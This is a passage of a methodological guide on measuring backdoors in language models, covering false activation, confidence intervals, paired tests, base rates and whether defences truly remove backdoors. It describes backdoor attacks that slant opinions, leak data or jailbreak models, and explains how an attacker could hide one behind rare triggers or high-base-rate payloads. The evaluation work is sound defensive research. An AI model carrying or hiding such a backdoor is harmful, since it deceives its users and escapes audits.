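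Individually, these differences are small. The DeepMind figure is about 11 replies in 200, and chance could account for some of it. The pattern across the three attacks is more convincing, because the contrast topic most similar to the target showed the largest increase each time (Harris for Biden, DeepMind for OpenAI, and euthanasia for abortion). If similarity had no influence, that would happen about once in 729 cases (9 × 9 × 9). The slant seems to spread weakly to the most similar subjects.

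Yan and colleagues note that an attacker who wants to keep the backdoor from spreading to a related topic can add unbiased examples about that topic to the training data. Training on near misses works the same way, and both make the spread harder for an evaluator to detect. If the attacker has added such examples about DeepMind, a test on DeepMind will show no bias, and the spread may appear only on AI companies that the attacker left out.

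### When activation near the trigger is what the attacker wants

A prompt either contains a string trigger such as "Quartz ledger:" or does not. Das and colleagues distinguish such syntactic triggers from semantic ones, which depend on what the input means. Whether a borderline prompt matches a semantic trigger is a matter of judgement. Yan and colleagues define theirs with a description, such as "discussing Joe Biden", because nobody could list every prompt that fits. Questions about the 2020 election or "the 46th president" may or may not fit that description.

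The attacker's aim determines whether activation on an input that resembles the trigger is a success or a failure. Hughes and colleagues trained one backdoor in their collection on prompts containing phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", then tested it with "Joe Biden", a name that never appeared in the training data. Activation counts as success because they wanted the model to generalise. If they had wanted the backdoor to respond only to the phrases in the training data, the same replies would be false activations.

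Whether activation on a similar date is false also depends on the attacker's goal. A model whose trigger is the year 2027 might also activate when the prompt mentions 2028. That is false activation if the attacker wanted only 2027, but not if they wanted harmful behaviour at any time after the model's release.

Some triggers combine a subject with a manner of speaking. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) includes a backdoor that activates when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Asking why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire" should not activate it, because the subject matches but the tone is ordinary. A near-trigger set for this backdoor needs both calm questions about Harry Potter and obsessive messages about something else, just as the two-word backdoor needed tests of each word alone. How much enthusiasm counts as obsession is harder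 to define.

An evaluator can handle borderline prompts by writing down the intended trigger rule before seeing any results. Two people can then sort the test prompts, without seeing the model's replies, into those that should activate the backdoor, those that should not, and those for which the rule gives no clear answer. The first group counts towards the success rate, the second counts towards the near-trigger rate, and the third gets its own rate. Researchers who plant the backdoor themselves can take the rule from the attack's design. An auditor who does not know the attacker's aim can still report a rate for each group, but cannot say whether an activation is false, meaning unintended by the attacker.

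A judge designed to measure attack success can miss false activation. For backdoors that slant opinions about a famous person, Hughes and colleagues use a judge that rates only negativity towards that person and leaves out replies that do not discuss them. This keeps unrelated negativity from inflating the success rate. But if the model also became hostile towards the target's colleagues, the judge would not detect that hostility. To measure false activation, the judge has to rate the attitude towards whomever the contrast prompt is about, for both the backdoored and the clean model.

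## Deciding how many prompts to run

The OpenAI backdoor raised the rate of negative replies about DeepMind from 6.2% to 11.5%. The higher figure is only 23 replies out of 200, and another 200 questions would have given a different number. Many published backdoor tests are about this size. *GREAT* (2025), which presents backdoors with emotional triggers, uses 200 prompts in each test set. Whether 200 prompts are enough depends on how small an effect the evaluator needs to detect and how often the clean model produces the payload.

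### The uncertainty in one rate

A confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit a measured one. The simplest 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. The square root is the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this calculation for tests with many questions. It works badly for very low rates, which are the ones that matter when measuring leaks. If the payload appears once in 200 prompts, the interval runs from −0.5% to 1.5%, and a negative rate is impossible. If the payload never appears, the interval has no width at all.

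The Wilson interval avoids both problems:

centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. The interval runs from the centre minus the half-width to the centre plus the half-width.

| Payloads | Prompts | Measured rate | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 1 | 200 | 0.5% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
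| 23 | 200 | 11.5% | 7.8% to 16.7% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0% | 0% to 0.13% |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.1% | 0.04% to 0.23% |

The clean model's 6.2% on DeepMind has an interval of about 3.6% to 10.4%, which overlaps the backdoored model's interval, so the increase may be partly or wholly due to chance. The last row matches the data-stealing backdoor in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. With a five-word trigger, it activated on about 5 of 5,000 ordinary queries. With a three-word trigger, the backdoored Qwen-7B activated on about 10, a rate with an interval of 0.1% to 0.4%. Even 5,000 queries can't show that the five-word trigger causes fewer false activations than the three-word trigger on this model.

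If the payload never appears in n prompts, the rule of three puts the true rate below about 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. This is because, if the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no payload is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. No activations in 200 prompts still allow a true rate of up to about 1.5%, and none in 3,000 allow up to about 0.1%. The Wilson interval is slightly wider because it allows for error in both directions, while the rule of three only sets an upper limit.

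*AutoBackdoor* (2025) reports that further training on clean data cut one backdoor's success rate to 0% and describes the backdoor as completely eliminated. The test used 100 triggered papers, so a true success rate of up to 3% would still be consistent with that result.

All these calculations treat the prompts as a random sample from the prompts the evaluator cares about. If the 200 prompts are all trivia questions, the interval does not apply to coding requests.

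### Giving every model the same prompts

The clean and backdoored models should answer the same prompts, so that a gap between their rates cannot come from one model getting easier prompts. To compare triggers that had appeared in the poisoned data with new ones, *GREAT* drew a separate random sample of 200 violent prompts for each kind of trigger, so the difference between the two success rates includes the difference between the samples.

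Shared prompts also let the evaluator compare the models prompt by prompt. Miller subtracts one model's score from the other's on every prompt, then calculates the standard error of these differences. The more the two models agree on which prompts are easy, the smaller this error gets. In an example with a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, Miller finds that pairing cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third without adding prompts. Likewise, for the difference in differences, the evaluator can calculate (B1 − B0) − (C1 − C0) for each prompt and take the standard error of the results.

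For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual test is McNemar's. It ignores the prompts on which the two models agree and compares two counts:

- b, the prompts on which only the backdoored model produces the payload
- c, the prompts on which only the clean model does

test statistic = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

If the models really have the same rate, this number exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose that on 200 prompts the clean model produces the payload 20 times and the backdoored model 32 times. Whether a rise from 10% to 16% is significant depends on how much the two sets of payloads overlap:

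| | Much overlap | Little overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both models produce the payload | 17 | 4 |
| Only the backdoored model (b) | 15 | 28 |
| Only the clean model (c) | 3 | 16 |
| Test statistic | 8.0 | 3.3 |

With much overlap the rise is clearly significant, and with little overlap it is not. A test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 7% in both cases, which is not significant at the usual 5% level. (The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal.)

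When b + c is below about 25, an exact version of the test is safer. It calculates how likely a fair coin, tossed b + c times, is to land at least as unevenly as b and c. *BadEngram* (2026) provides a real case, a jailbreaking backdoor tested on 115 harmful requests with the trigger "drifting foundry sway". The counts follow from the published percentages:

| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
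|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 3 of 115 (2.6%) | 9 of 115 (7.8%) |
| Backdoored model | 0 of 115 (0.0%) | 77 of 115 (67.0%) |

The trigger's effect is clear without a statistical test. But the results don't establish that poisoning made the model safer without the trigger. The models disagreed on three untriggered requests, all in the same direction, which would happen a quarter of the time if either direction were equally likely. By the rule of three, the backdoored model's true rate without the trigger could also be as high as 2.6%, the rate measured for the clean model.

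The trigger may also affect the clean model, whose compliance rose from 3 requests to 9. If those 9 include the original 3, the p-value is about 3%. If the two groups do not overlap, it is about 15%. The overlap cannot be determined from the four rates alone, so an evaluator should publish b and c as well.

Testing many classes of near-trigger input also raises the chance of a false alarm. At the 5% level, seven independent comparisons have a 30% chance of producing at least one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, corrects for this across every comparison the evaluator ran, including any left out of the report.

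### Repeated samples and repeated training

An evaluator with only 50 prompts might run each one five times and count 250 results. Miller separates the two sources of variation involved:

variance of the measured rate = (variance between prompts + variance within a prompt ÷ K) ÷ n

Running each prompt more times reduces only the variance among replies to the same prompt. In Miller's example, where the chance of success on each question is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, two replies per question cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of replies can cut it by more than two thirds. Doubling the number of questions cuts the variance by half, and quadrupling the number cuts it by three quarters. If every reply takes the same resources, adding prompts is therefore better than repeating them. Repeated replies are useful when prompts are scarce, or when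 the evaluator wants to know which particular prompts produce the payload.

CrowdStrike's 250 replies per version of its prompt came from 50 tasks, so they count for somewhere between 50 and 250 independent results. Treating them as 250 independent prompts makes the confidence interval too narrow. The same happens if the evaluator writes five variants of each prompt, for instance by adding five different near-trigger strings, and counts each variant as independent. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while allowing for the groups gave 1.34. Cutting a standard error to a third takes nine times as many independent prompts.

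Language-model evaluations often seem to understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, so correct intervals would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide. When a test includes variants of one question, the paper resamples whole questions instead of single replies. It also compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. An evaluator of backdoors can do the same by running the clean model twice. If the two runs differ by 3 points, a 3-point gap between the clean and the backdoored model means little.

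Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the variation, because this changes the behaviour that the evaluator wants to measure. Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. In his example, lowering it also triples the variance between questions. A backdoored model that produces the payload in 10% of its replies to a prompt may never produce it at temperature zero, because it then always picks the most likely next word. The test would then miss a leak that still occurs in ordinary use.

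More prompts and more replies give a better estimate for one trained model, but they can't show how the attack would turn out if someone trained the model again. Results can vary as widely between training runs as they did among the identically trained models of Dubiński and colleagues. If the true success rates of models trained with different random seeds have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average over five models has a standard error of about 4.5 points (10 ÷ √5), even with a million prompts per model. An evaluator needs extra training runs to claim that one attack method leaks less than another, but not to audit a particular released model.

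### How a base rate hides a leak

Suppose a backdoored model produces the payload on 0.1% of untriggered prompts. If a clean model never produces it, one sighting is enough to show that something is wrong, and the evaluator only has to run enough prompts to see it once:

chance of seeing at least one payload = 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

With 200 prompts the chance is 18%. With about 3,000 it reaches 95%.

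If the clean model already produces the payload on 2% of prompts, seeing it proves nothing. The evaluator has to show that 2.1% differs from 2.0%, and the number of prompts needed per model is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true rates of the two models. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% significance level. For 2.0% and 2.1%, the answer is about 315,000 prompts per model, more than 100 times as many as with a base rate of zero. The table gives the number for other cases.

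| Clean model's rate | Backdoor adds 5 points | Backdoor adds 1 point | Backdoor adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (95% chance of seeing one payload) | 60 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 2% | 270 | 3,800 | 315,000 |
| 20% | 1,100 | 25,600 | 2.5 million |
| 50% | 1,600 | 39,000 | 3.9 million |

With 200 prompts per model, an evaluator cannot reliably detect a 5-point leak when the base rate is 2%. When a test of this size finds no leak, writers often report "no false activation", but the result supports only "no more than a few points".

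The formula assumes that the two models' replies are unrelated, so running both models on the same prompts can lower the number needed. If half of the clean model's payloads fall on prompts where the backdoored model also produces the payload, McNemar's test needs about 165,000 prompts instead of 315,000. If all of them did, it would need about 8,000, but that will not happen with models whose replies vary from run to run. Given the degree of overlap, *evalci* can simulate such cases and estimate how many prompts a test needs or how likely a given test is to succeed.

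A narrower definition of the payload can reduce the number of prompts further. If an attacker wants a coding assistant to write insecure code that connects to a particular server, counting all insecure code gives a high base rate. Searching only for that server's address brings the base rate close to zero, so a few thousand prompts are enough to detect a 0.1% leak. This works only if the evaluator knows what the attacker wants, which an auditor usually doesn't.

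### What a rate means in use

When triggers are rare, most activations can come from untriggered prompts, as in the example of the data-stealing backdoor. If a share t of all prompts contains the trigger, then

share of payload outputs that come from triggered prompts = t × B1 ÷ (t × B1 + (1 − t) × B0)

Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the success rate is 95% and the trigger-free rate is 0.1%. Among a million prompts, the 10 with the trigger produce about 9.5 payloads and the others produce about 1,000, so under 1% of the payloads come from triggered prompts. The table shows this share for other values, with the success rate fixed at 95%.

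| Prompts with the trigger | B0 = 1% | B0 = 0.1% | B0 = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 91% | 99.9% |

If the clean model also produces the payload, the evaluator should replace B1 with B1 − C1 and B0 with B0 − C0 to count only the backdoor's contribution. The remainder is then the share of activations that are false. If the clean rate is 2% and the trigger-free rate is 2.1%, a million trigger-free prompts still produce about 1,000 false activations, mixed in with 20,000 payloads that the model would have produced anyway.

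An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore needs a trigger-free rate about as low as the trigger's frequency in prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the trigger-free rate must be about 0.001% for even half of the activations to come from triggered prompts. By the rule of three, confirming a rate that low takes more than 300,000 untriggered prompts with no payload, and few published tests use nearly that many. A more common trigger raises the share of activations that come from triggered prompts, but ordinary users then set off the backdoor more often. Choosing a payload with a high base rate is the easier way to hide, because people are unlikely to investigate one more rude or careless reply.

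An auditor who does not know the trigger is more likely to find the backdoor through leakage than by happening to sample a prompt that contains the trigger. If the trigger appears in one of every 100,000 prompts, the chance that a random sample of 3,000 includes it is about 3%. If the model leaks the payload on 0.1% of prompts, the chance of seeing a leak in the same sample is 95%, provided that the clean model never produces the payload. But the prompts that led to those payloads will almost never contain the trigger, so searching them for a common word is unlikely to reveal it.

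Using the formula requires an estimate of t. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) describes an attack whose trigger appears in the model's own replies, and it uses the word "dormant", which was chosen after counting word frequencies in three collections of chatbot conversations. The share of conversations that contain a word depends on the collection. Even "is" ranges from 85% to 96%, and specialised words are likely to vary far more between, say, a medical service and a coding service. Rare words are also hard to count. A word that occurs in one conversation in 100,000 would appear in only about 10 of a million conversations, so chance alone could easily make the count 5 or 18.

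### Finding the prompt counts behind published tables

Readers can often check a published sample size against the reported percentages, because a rate measured on n prompts has to be a whole number divided by n. The clean LLaMA-2 jailbreaking rates from Li and colleagues fail this check. The stated test set has 120 prompts, but the rates are multiples of 1/19. For the 7B model, the rate is 21.05% (4/19) without the trigger and 26.32% (5/19) with it. A rate of 21.05% on 120 prompts would require 25.26 compliant responses, which is not a whole number.

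Test sets of 38, 57 or any other multiple of 19 would also fit, up to 114 within the stated 120. But with 114 prompts, all four counts (two for the 7B model and two for the 13B) would have to be multiples of six, which would happen by chance about once in 1,300 cases. The test set therefore most likely had 19 prompts. A backdoored Qwen-7B elsewhere in the benchmark has success rates of 84.21%, 89.47% and 100%, which support this because they equal 16, 17 and 19 out of 19.

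With 19 prompts, the Wilson interval is about 9% to 43% for the clean rate of 21.05%, and about 12% to 49% for the 26.32% rate. After the BadNets attack, the same model complied with 35.40% of untriggered requests. That is inside the interval for the clean rate, so the apparent 14-point rise may not be false activation.

The backdoored models seem to have been tested on more prompts than the clean model. Of the 20 jailbreaking rates published for backdoored LLaMA-2 models, 16 are whole multiples of 1/99. For example, the 87.88% success rate of BadNets on the 7B model equals 87/99. If the counts are 87 of 99 for the backdoored model and 5 of 19 for the clean one, the attack's net effect of 61.6 points has a 95% interval of roughly 38 to 77 points. The attack clearly worked, but most of the uncertainty about how well comes from the clean model, which takes less work to test because it needs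 no poisoning.

Other figures in the benchmark also disagree with the stated counts:

- The clean Mistral complied with 83.21% of triggered requests. No test set of fewer than 131 prompts can give that percentage in a single run.
- For attacks that steer a model's internal activity while it runs, all 16 jailbreaking rates are multiples of 1/520. The data has 520 prompts in total, with 400 set aside for building the attack and 120 for testing, so the published rates probably include the 400.
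- For forced refusals, the stated test set has 200 prompts. The smallest rate above zero would be 0.5%, but the table has clean rates of 0.13% and 0.21%. These might be averages over repeated runs.

The number of prompts can also change within one row of a table. *CROW* (2024), a paper on a defence against backdoors, tests a code-inserting backdoor in CodeLlama-7B on 164 programming tasks. The success rate without a defence is 63.41%, which fits 104 of 164. After pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, the rate is 33.02%, which fits 35 of 106 but no whole number out of 164. After the paper's own defence it is 0.87%, which fits 1 of 115. The researchers may have counted only usable programs. If so, the rates describe different sets of tasks, and the comparison between them is no longer paired. The interval for 1 in 115 is about 0.2% to 4.8%.

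Authors can show how many replies each percentage is based on by printing the count beside it, as in "4/19 (21.05%)", and saying which replies they left out.

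## Judging whether a defence has removed a backdoor

CROW's drop from 63.41% to 0.87% is easy to interpret because a clean model never writes the attacker's line of code. Against that backdoor, a defence should bring the rate to zero. For an open-ended payload, zero is the wrong target, and a defence that undoes the attack brings the backdoored model back to the base rate C1 and no further. If D1 is the defended model's payload rate on triggered prompts, then

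share of the backdoor removed = (B1 − D1) ÷ (B1 − C1)

At 100%, the defended model behaves like the clean one on this measure. Below 100%, part of the backdoor remains. Above 100%, the defence has changed something else, for example by making the model refuse more often.

The positive Biden attack on Alpaca raised positive replies from 82.5% to 93.0%. A defence that lowered the rate back to 82.5% would have removed the whole backdoor with a drop of only 10.5 points. One that lowered it to 40% would look five times as effective if judged by the drop, but it would have given the model a new slant against Biden. The formula is unstable when B1 and C1 are this close, so evaluators should report all three rates beside the result.

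### Defences against virtual prompt injection

Yan and colleagues tested a debiasing prompt, which asks the model to answer accurately and without bias. On a backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo, it cut negative replies about Biden from 29% to 12%. The clean model's rate was 0.5%, so the prompt removed (29 − 12) ÷ (29 − 0.5), or about 60%, of the excess negative replies. The drop alone could make the defence look more effective than it was, because the model was still negative about 24 times as often as the clean one. The same kind of prompt had almost no effect on the slant in Alpaca 7B, perhaps because that model follows such instructions poorly.

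Filtering the training data worked better. The replies in poisoned examples often fit their questions badly, because the instruction that slanted the replies is missing from the questions. Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT rate the quality of every training example, without telling it anything about the attack, and trained Alpaca 7B only on the highly rated ones. The share of replies about Biden that were negative fell from 44.5% to about the clean model's rate of 0%. They give the exact figure only in a chart.

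The filter was less effective against negative steering on abortion and positive steering on Biden and abortion. Much of the difference comes from how many poisoned examples it left behind. Each attack started with 520 poisoned examples among 52,002. The last column below is calculated from the published percentages.

| Attack | Examples left after filtering | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples left |
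|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, OpenAI | 9,139 | 0.03% | about 3 |
| Code injection | 9,142 | 0.07% | about 6 |
| Positive, OpenAI | 9,148 | 0.13% | about 12 |
| Negative, Biden | 9,170 | 0.15% | about 14 |
| Negative, abortion | 9,199 | 0.70% | about 64 |
| Positive, abortion | 9,217 | 0.90% | about 83 |
| Positive, Biden | 9,260 | 1.14% | about 106 |

For positive steering on Biden, the poisoned share rose from 1% to 1.14% because the filter discarded ordinary examples slightly more often than poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues found that ChatGPT preferred positive replies to negative ones of similar quality. This preference could also make a model trained on the filtered data more positive even if nobody had poisoned the data. The clean model used to judge this defence should therefore be trained on clean data that has gone through the same filter.

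The 14 examples that survived in the negative Biden attack are a larger share of the training data than the 52 examples (0.1%) that raised the rate of negative replies to 40% in another experiment. Either 14 examples are too few whatever their share, or the surviving examples were the least slanted, which would also explain their high ratings.

Yan and colleagues also diluted the poison with harmless examples about the same topic. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, 44.5% of replies about Biden were negative. Adding as many harmless Biden examples as poisoned ones lowered this to 21.5%, and adding twice as many lowered it to 13.0%. The rate without poisoning is at most 0.5%, so more than a quarter of the backdoor's effect remained after the larger addition.

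### When the rate falls below the clean model's

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* is one of the defence papers that report the clean model's rate on triggered prompts. The defence plants several backdoors with known triggers and nonsense payloads, which the model is meant to merge with the attacker's backdoor. Further training teaches the model to answer normally when the planted triggers appear. The paper tests this on 218 instructions, with GPT-4o judging whether each reply shows the payload. In the table, the trigger is a rewrite of the prompt into a fixed sentence structure.

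| Payload | Model | Clean (C1) | Backdoored (B1) | Defended (D1) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | Llama2-7B | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Refusals | Qwen3-8B | 8.7% | 88.5% | 1.8% | 109% |
| Refusals | Llama2-7B | 33.0% | 87.2% | 1.8% | 158% |

The paper treats a lower rate as better throughout, so 1.8% counts as a near-perfect result for Llama2-7B. But the clean model refused a third of these prompts. The rewriting can badly damage a prompt. In the paper's example, a question about a car's average speed becomes a statement with no question in it. A defended model that almost never refuses such prompts has learned to answer some that an ordinary model would refuse. That could be an improvement, or the model could now be making up answers to meaningless questions.

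The attack success rate does not show whether a model follows triggered instructions correctly, so an evaluator also has to look at the replies. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* does this for Qwen3-1.7B, with insults as the payload. Against the sentence-structure trigger, the attack success rate was 0% whether the defence had planted two triggers or four. However, the model correctly followed 58.7% of triggered instructions with two planted triggers and 68.7% with four.

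For a jailbreaking backdoor, a low rate can mean that the model refuses more of everything. Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, also plant a backdoor and remove it, but theirs has the same kind of payload as the attacker's. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the planted trigger. They report no clean model's rate on these requests, and judge the result against the rate without a trigger. In one test, they put three backdoors into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

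| Harmful requests | Before the defence | After the defence |
|---|---|---|
| With a random string as the trigger | 71.72% | 0.00% |
| With Shakespearean style as the trigger | 89.90% | 4.04% |
| With a sentence structure as the trigger | 56.57% | 0.00% |
| Without a trigger | 42.42% | 0.00% |

The defence also lowered the baseline, the rate at which the model complied with untriggered requests, from 42 of 99 to zero. Without a clean model for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the original 42% came from the poison and how much from ordinary fine-tuning. The fall to zero suggests that the defence made the model more cautious in general, as training on refusals would.

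The caution that refusal training adds does not explain the whole result, however. In a test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Iwahana and colleagues trained a backdoored model on refusals without first planting another backdoor. The attack's success rate with the random string fell from 83.84% to 57.58%, compared with 1.01% under their full method. These are single runs on 99 prompts, with refusals identified by keywords, but the gap between the two methods is too large for sampling error to explain.

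For a jailbreaking backdoor, a success rate below the clean model's may be welcome. The drawback would be refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Iwahana and colleagues checked usefulness with MT-Bench, a general test on which GPT-4o scored replies out of 10, and the Qwen model's score rose from 4.97 to 5.34. That is good evidence against general damage, but MT-Bench is unlikely to contain many harmless requests that sound harmful. BEEAR, an earlier defence that they ran for comparison, cut the success rate with the random string from 83.84% to 8.08%, but the MT-Bench score fell from 5.30 to 1.59.

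An evaluator can measure such side effects by also applying the defence to the clean model. If the clean model's payload rate drops too, the defence suppresses the behaviour whether or not there is a backdoor.

Some side effects do not involve the payload. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, edit a model's weights to delete the direction in its internal activity that distinguishes triggered from untriggered replies. In a model with a backdoor that makes its replies hostile, deleting this direction alone made the model give more harmful answers, because the direction overlapped with those that control refusal. Measuring only the hostile tone would have missed this damage. Their full method leaves four refusal directions intact to avoid it.

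### Using the untriggered model as the target

Kim and colleagues' definition of removal can be used when no clean model is available. The defended model should answer triggered prompts as the backdoored model answers the same prompts without the trigger, and its ordinary behaviour should not change.

Defining success as the model answering as though the trigger were absent works only if the backdoored model behaves normally without the trigger. One backdoored LLaMA-3 slanted its opinions on 6.06% of untriggered prompts, and a defence could meet the definition while leaving that rate unchanged. The definition also doesn't account for the trigger's ordinary meaning. If the trigger were "Respond Spanish:", a model that answered as though it were absent would be ignoring a reasonable instruction. Comparing the defended model's rate of the target behaviour on triggered prompts with the clean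 model's rate on the same prompts addresses both problems.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) defines both a clean model and a backdoored one, but its formulas for attack success rate and clean accuracy use only the backdoored model, so they omit the clean rate.

### A removal that only changed the wording

A defence can also appear to succeed because the payload detector is too narrow. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." whenever a request began with "Current year: 2024". They tried two ways of removing the backdoor, both of which start by identifying the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that contribute most to the payload. One method switches off up to 32 of the roughly 1,000 heads. The other adds up the average activity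 of the top 32 heads on triggered prompts to make a "backdoor vector", then subtracts it from the model's internal state at one layer.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers* (ICML 2026) claims that a vector built from selected attention heads can completely neutralise a backdoor. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the exact target sentence. On 256 triggered prompts, switching off 32 heads lowered the success rate from 100% to 69.53% in Llama-2. The vector lowered it from 100% to 4.69% in Llama-2 and to 25.00% in Qwen. Vectors built from randomly chosen heads barely lowered it, so the effect was specific to the selected heads.

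In early 2026, an independent researcher reproduced both methods for this payload, using the published code and the same two models. The success rates were similar to the original ones, including on 256 new prompts that had not been part of the fine-tuning. The researcher then sorted the replies, with and without the trigger, into four categories:

- Good: an appropriate and accurate answer.
- Strange: an appropriate answer with irrelevant material or small typing errors.
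- Wrong: an answer that contains something false, misses the question or breaks one of its conditions.
- Refused: an explicit refusal or an excuse for not answering.

Gemini 3 Flash sorted the replies, taking all replies to the same prompt in one batch so that it would apply the same standard to each. The researcher also labelled 280 replies by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them, or 91.4%. After rereading the 24 disagreements together with Gemini's reasoning, the researcher attributed 13 to errors by Gemini and 11 to errors in the human labels, which gives Gemini an accuracy of 95.4%. The 91.4% is the safer figure, because Gemini's reasoning may have swayed the second reading, and the 95.4% assumes that every label they agreed on was correct.

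With 32 heads switched off, Llama-2 still refused about 99% of triggered requests, although the exact sentence appeared in only about 65% of replies. In 58 of the 256 replies, the model had only changed the wording, for example to "We are sorry." The method had therefore removed about 1% of the backdoor, not the roughly 30% it appeared to have removed. Both models also began to refuse harmless requests without the trigger, and as more heads were disabled, this harm appeared no later than the benefit.

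For the vector, the researcher proposed a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural rate = 1 − (share of good answers after removal ÷ share expected from the baseline)

The baseline is how the model performs when there is no trigger. For Llama-2, 30.47% of answers were good after removal and the expected share was 65.63%:

1 − (30.47 ÷ 65.63) = 53.6%

The behavioural rate was 100% before removal, so the vector had removed 46% of the backdoor's effect, not 95%. For Qwen the shares were 20.70% and 73.83%, which gives a behavioural rate of 72.0% and lowers the estimated removal from 75% to 28%.

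This is another form of the share of room used. If every answer that isn't good counts as the payload, the rate after removal is 69.53% and the base rate is 34.37%, and (69.53 − 34.37) ÷ (100 − 34.37) is again 53.6%. The formula treats a model that still refuses the same as one that tries to answer and gets it wrong, so the refusal rate should be reported too.

The 46% is also the most favourable figure for Llama-2, because the researcher tried the vector at every layer and used layer 11, which gave the most good answers. Layer 20 had scored best on the exact-sentence measure, but only about 3% of the answers there were good, roughly a tenth of the share at layer 11. At layer 20, the vector had removed only about 5% of the backdoor's effect.

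The study covers only one payload and two models with 7 billion parameters, both several generations old. A fixed refusal is prone to this kind of error because a model can reword it without changing what it does. The gap would probably be smaller for payloads that a judge already identifies by meaning. The percentages are also uncertain. The two Llama-2 shares correspond to 78 and 168 good answers out of 256, and if the samples were independent, the 95% interval for the behavioural rate would run from about 43% to 62%.

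A weak baseline is a larger problem because it makes a defence look better than it is. The researcher found that the fine-tuning data was poor and had made Qwen worse even without the trigger. If Llama-2's baseline should have been 80% good answers instead of 65.63%, its behavioural rate would be 62%. A matching fine-tune without the backdoor would separate the harm done by the data from that done by the backdoor.

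These limits do not affect the simplest finding. At layer 20, Llama-2 answered 69.5% of triggered requests with only the sentence "Sorry. I can not help with that.", and the exact-sentence measure counted all these replies as successes for the defence.

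## What published results report and what they leave out

The original study counted only exact copies of one refusal sentence, so an independent researcher had to repeat the experiments to find that Llama-2 was still refusing, in different words. Most readers of a backdoor paper cannot repeat its experiments, so their conclusions depend on which numbers it reports.

### Two overviews of the field

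In *ELBA-Bench*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier benchmarks for a "singular focus" on the ASR that neglects behaviour on clean inputs and stealth. Their benchmark covers 12 attack methods and more than 1,300 experiments. Besides the ASR, it measures clean accuracy, a false triggered rate, and, with two further metrics, how much a trigger changes an input's meaning and fluency.

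For open-ended payloads, however, its main tables give little information about false activation or base rates. They report the false triggered rate for two classification tasks but not for jailbreaking, and only success rates for question answering. The jailbreaking table has no row for an unattacked model. The reasoning table has one, but it gives only accuracy, with a dash under ASR.

The missing base rates matter even where the reader can guess them. For the BadNets attack on Llama-2-7B, *ELBA-Bench* lists success rates of 51.50% on film reviews (two classes), 27.38% on news (four classes) and 7.93% on encyclopedia entries (fourteen classes). If the test sets are balanced, an unattacked model would score about 50%, 25% and 7%, so the attack seems to have had no effect on these three tasks.

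It also defines the refusal rate incorrectly, as the share of triggered requests that the model refuses. One attack has a refusal rate of 97.5% and a success rate of 87.0%, and a model cannot refuse 97.5% of requests and comply with 87% of the same ones. The refusal rate must therefore come from harmful requests without the trigger. Subtracting it from 100% gives the trigger-free rate, B0, which is 2.5% for this attack and 12.5% for the worst attack on the same model.

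Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, examined 65 papers. They found few standard metrics across tasks and noted that authors commonly count an attack as successful if its ASR is above 90%. By that standard, the positive Biden attack on Alpaca succeeded and the negative one failed, although the negative one changed about four times as many replies.

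The review proposes definitions for attack success rate (ASR), clean performance, persistence and several kinds of stealth. Its notation includes a model trained on clean data, but its formula for ASR uses only the poisoned model. It defines persistence as the ASR that remains after a defence, so the implied target is zero whatever the base rate.

Both overviews judge stealth largely by whether someone would notice the trigger in the data or the poison inside the model. A user is more likely to notice unexpected replies. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study that includes pixel-level measures of stealth, recommends that researchers state which kind of stealth they mean and report it beside the ASR. Its reporting template includes accuracy on clean inputs but not how often a clean model produces the payload.

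### Nine papers and five measurements

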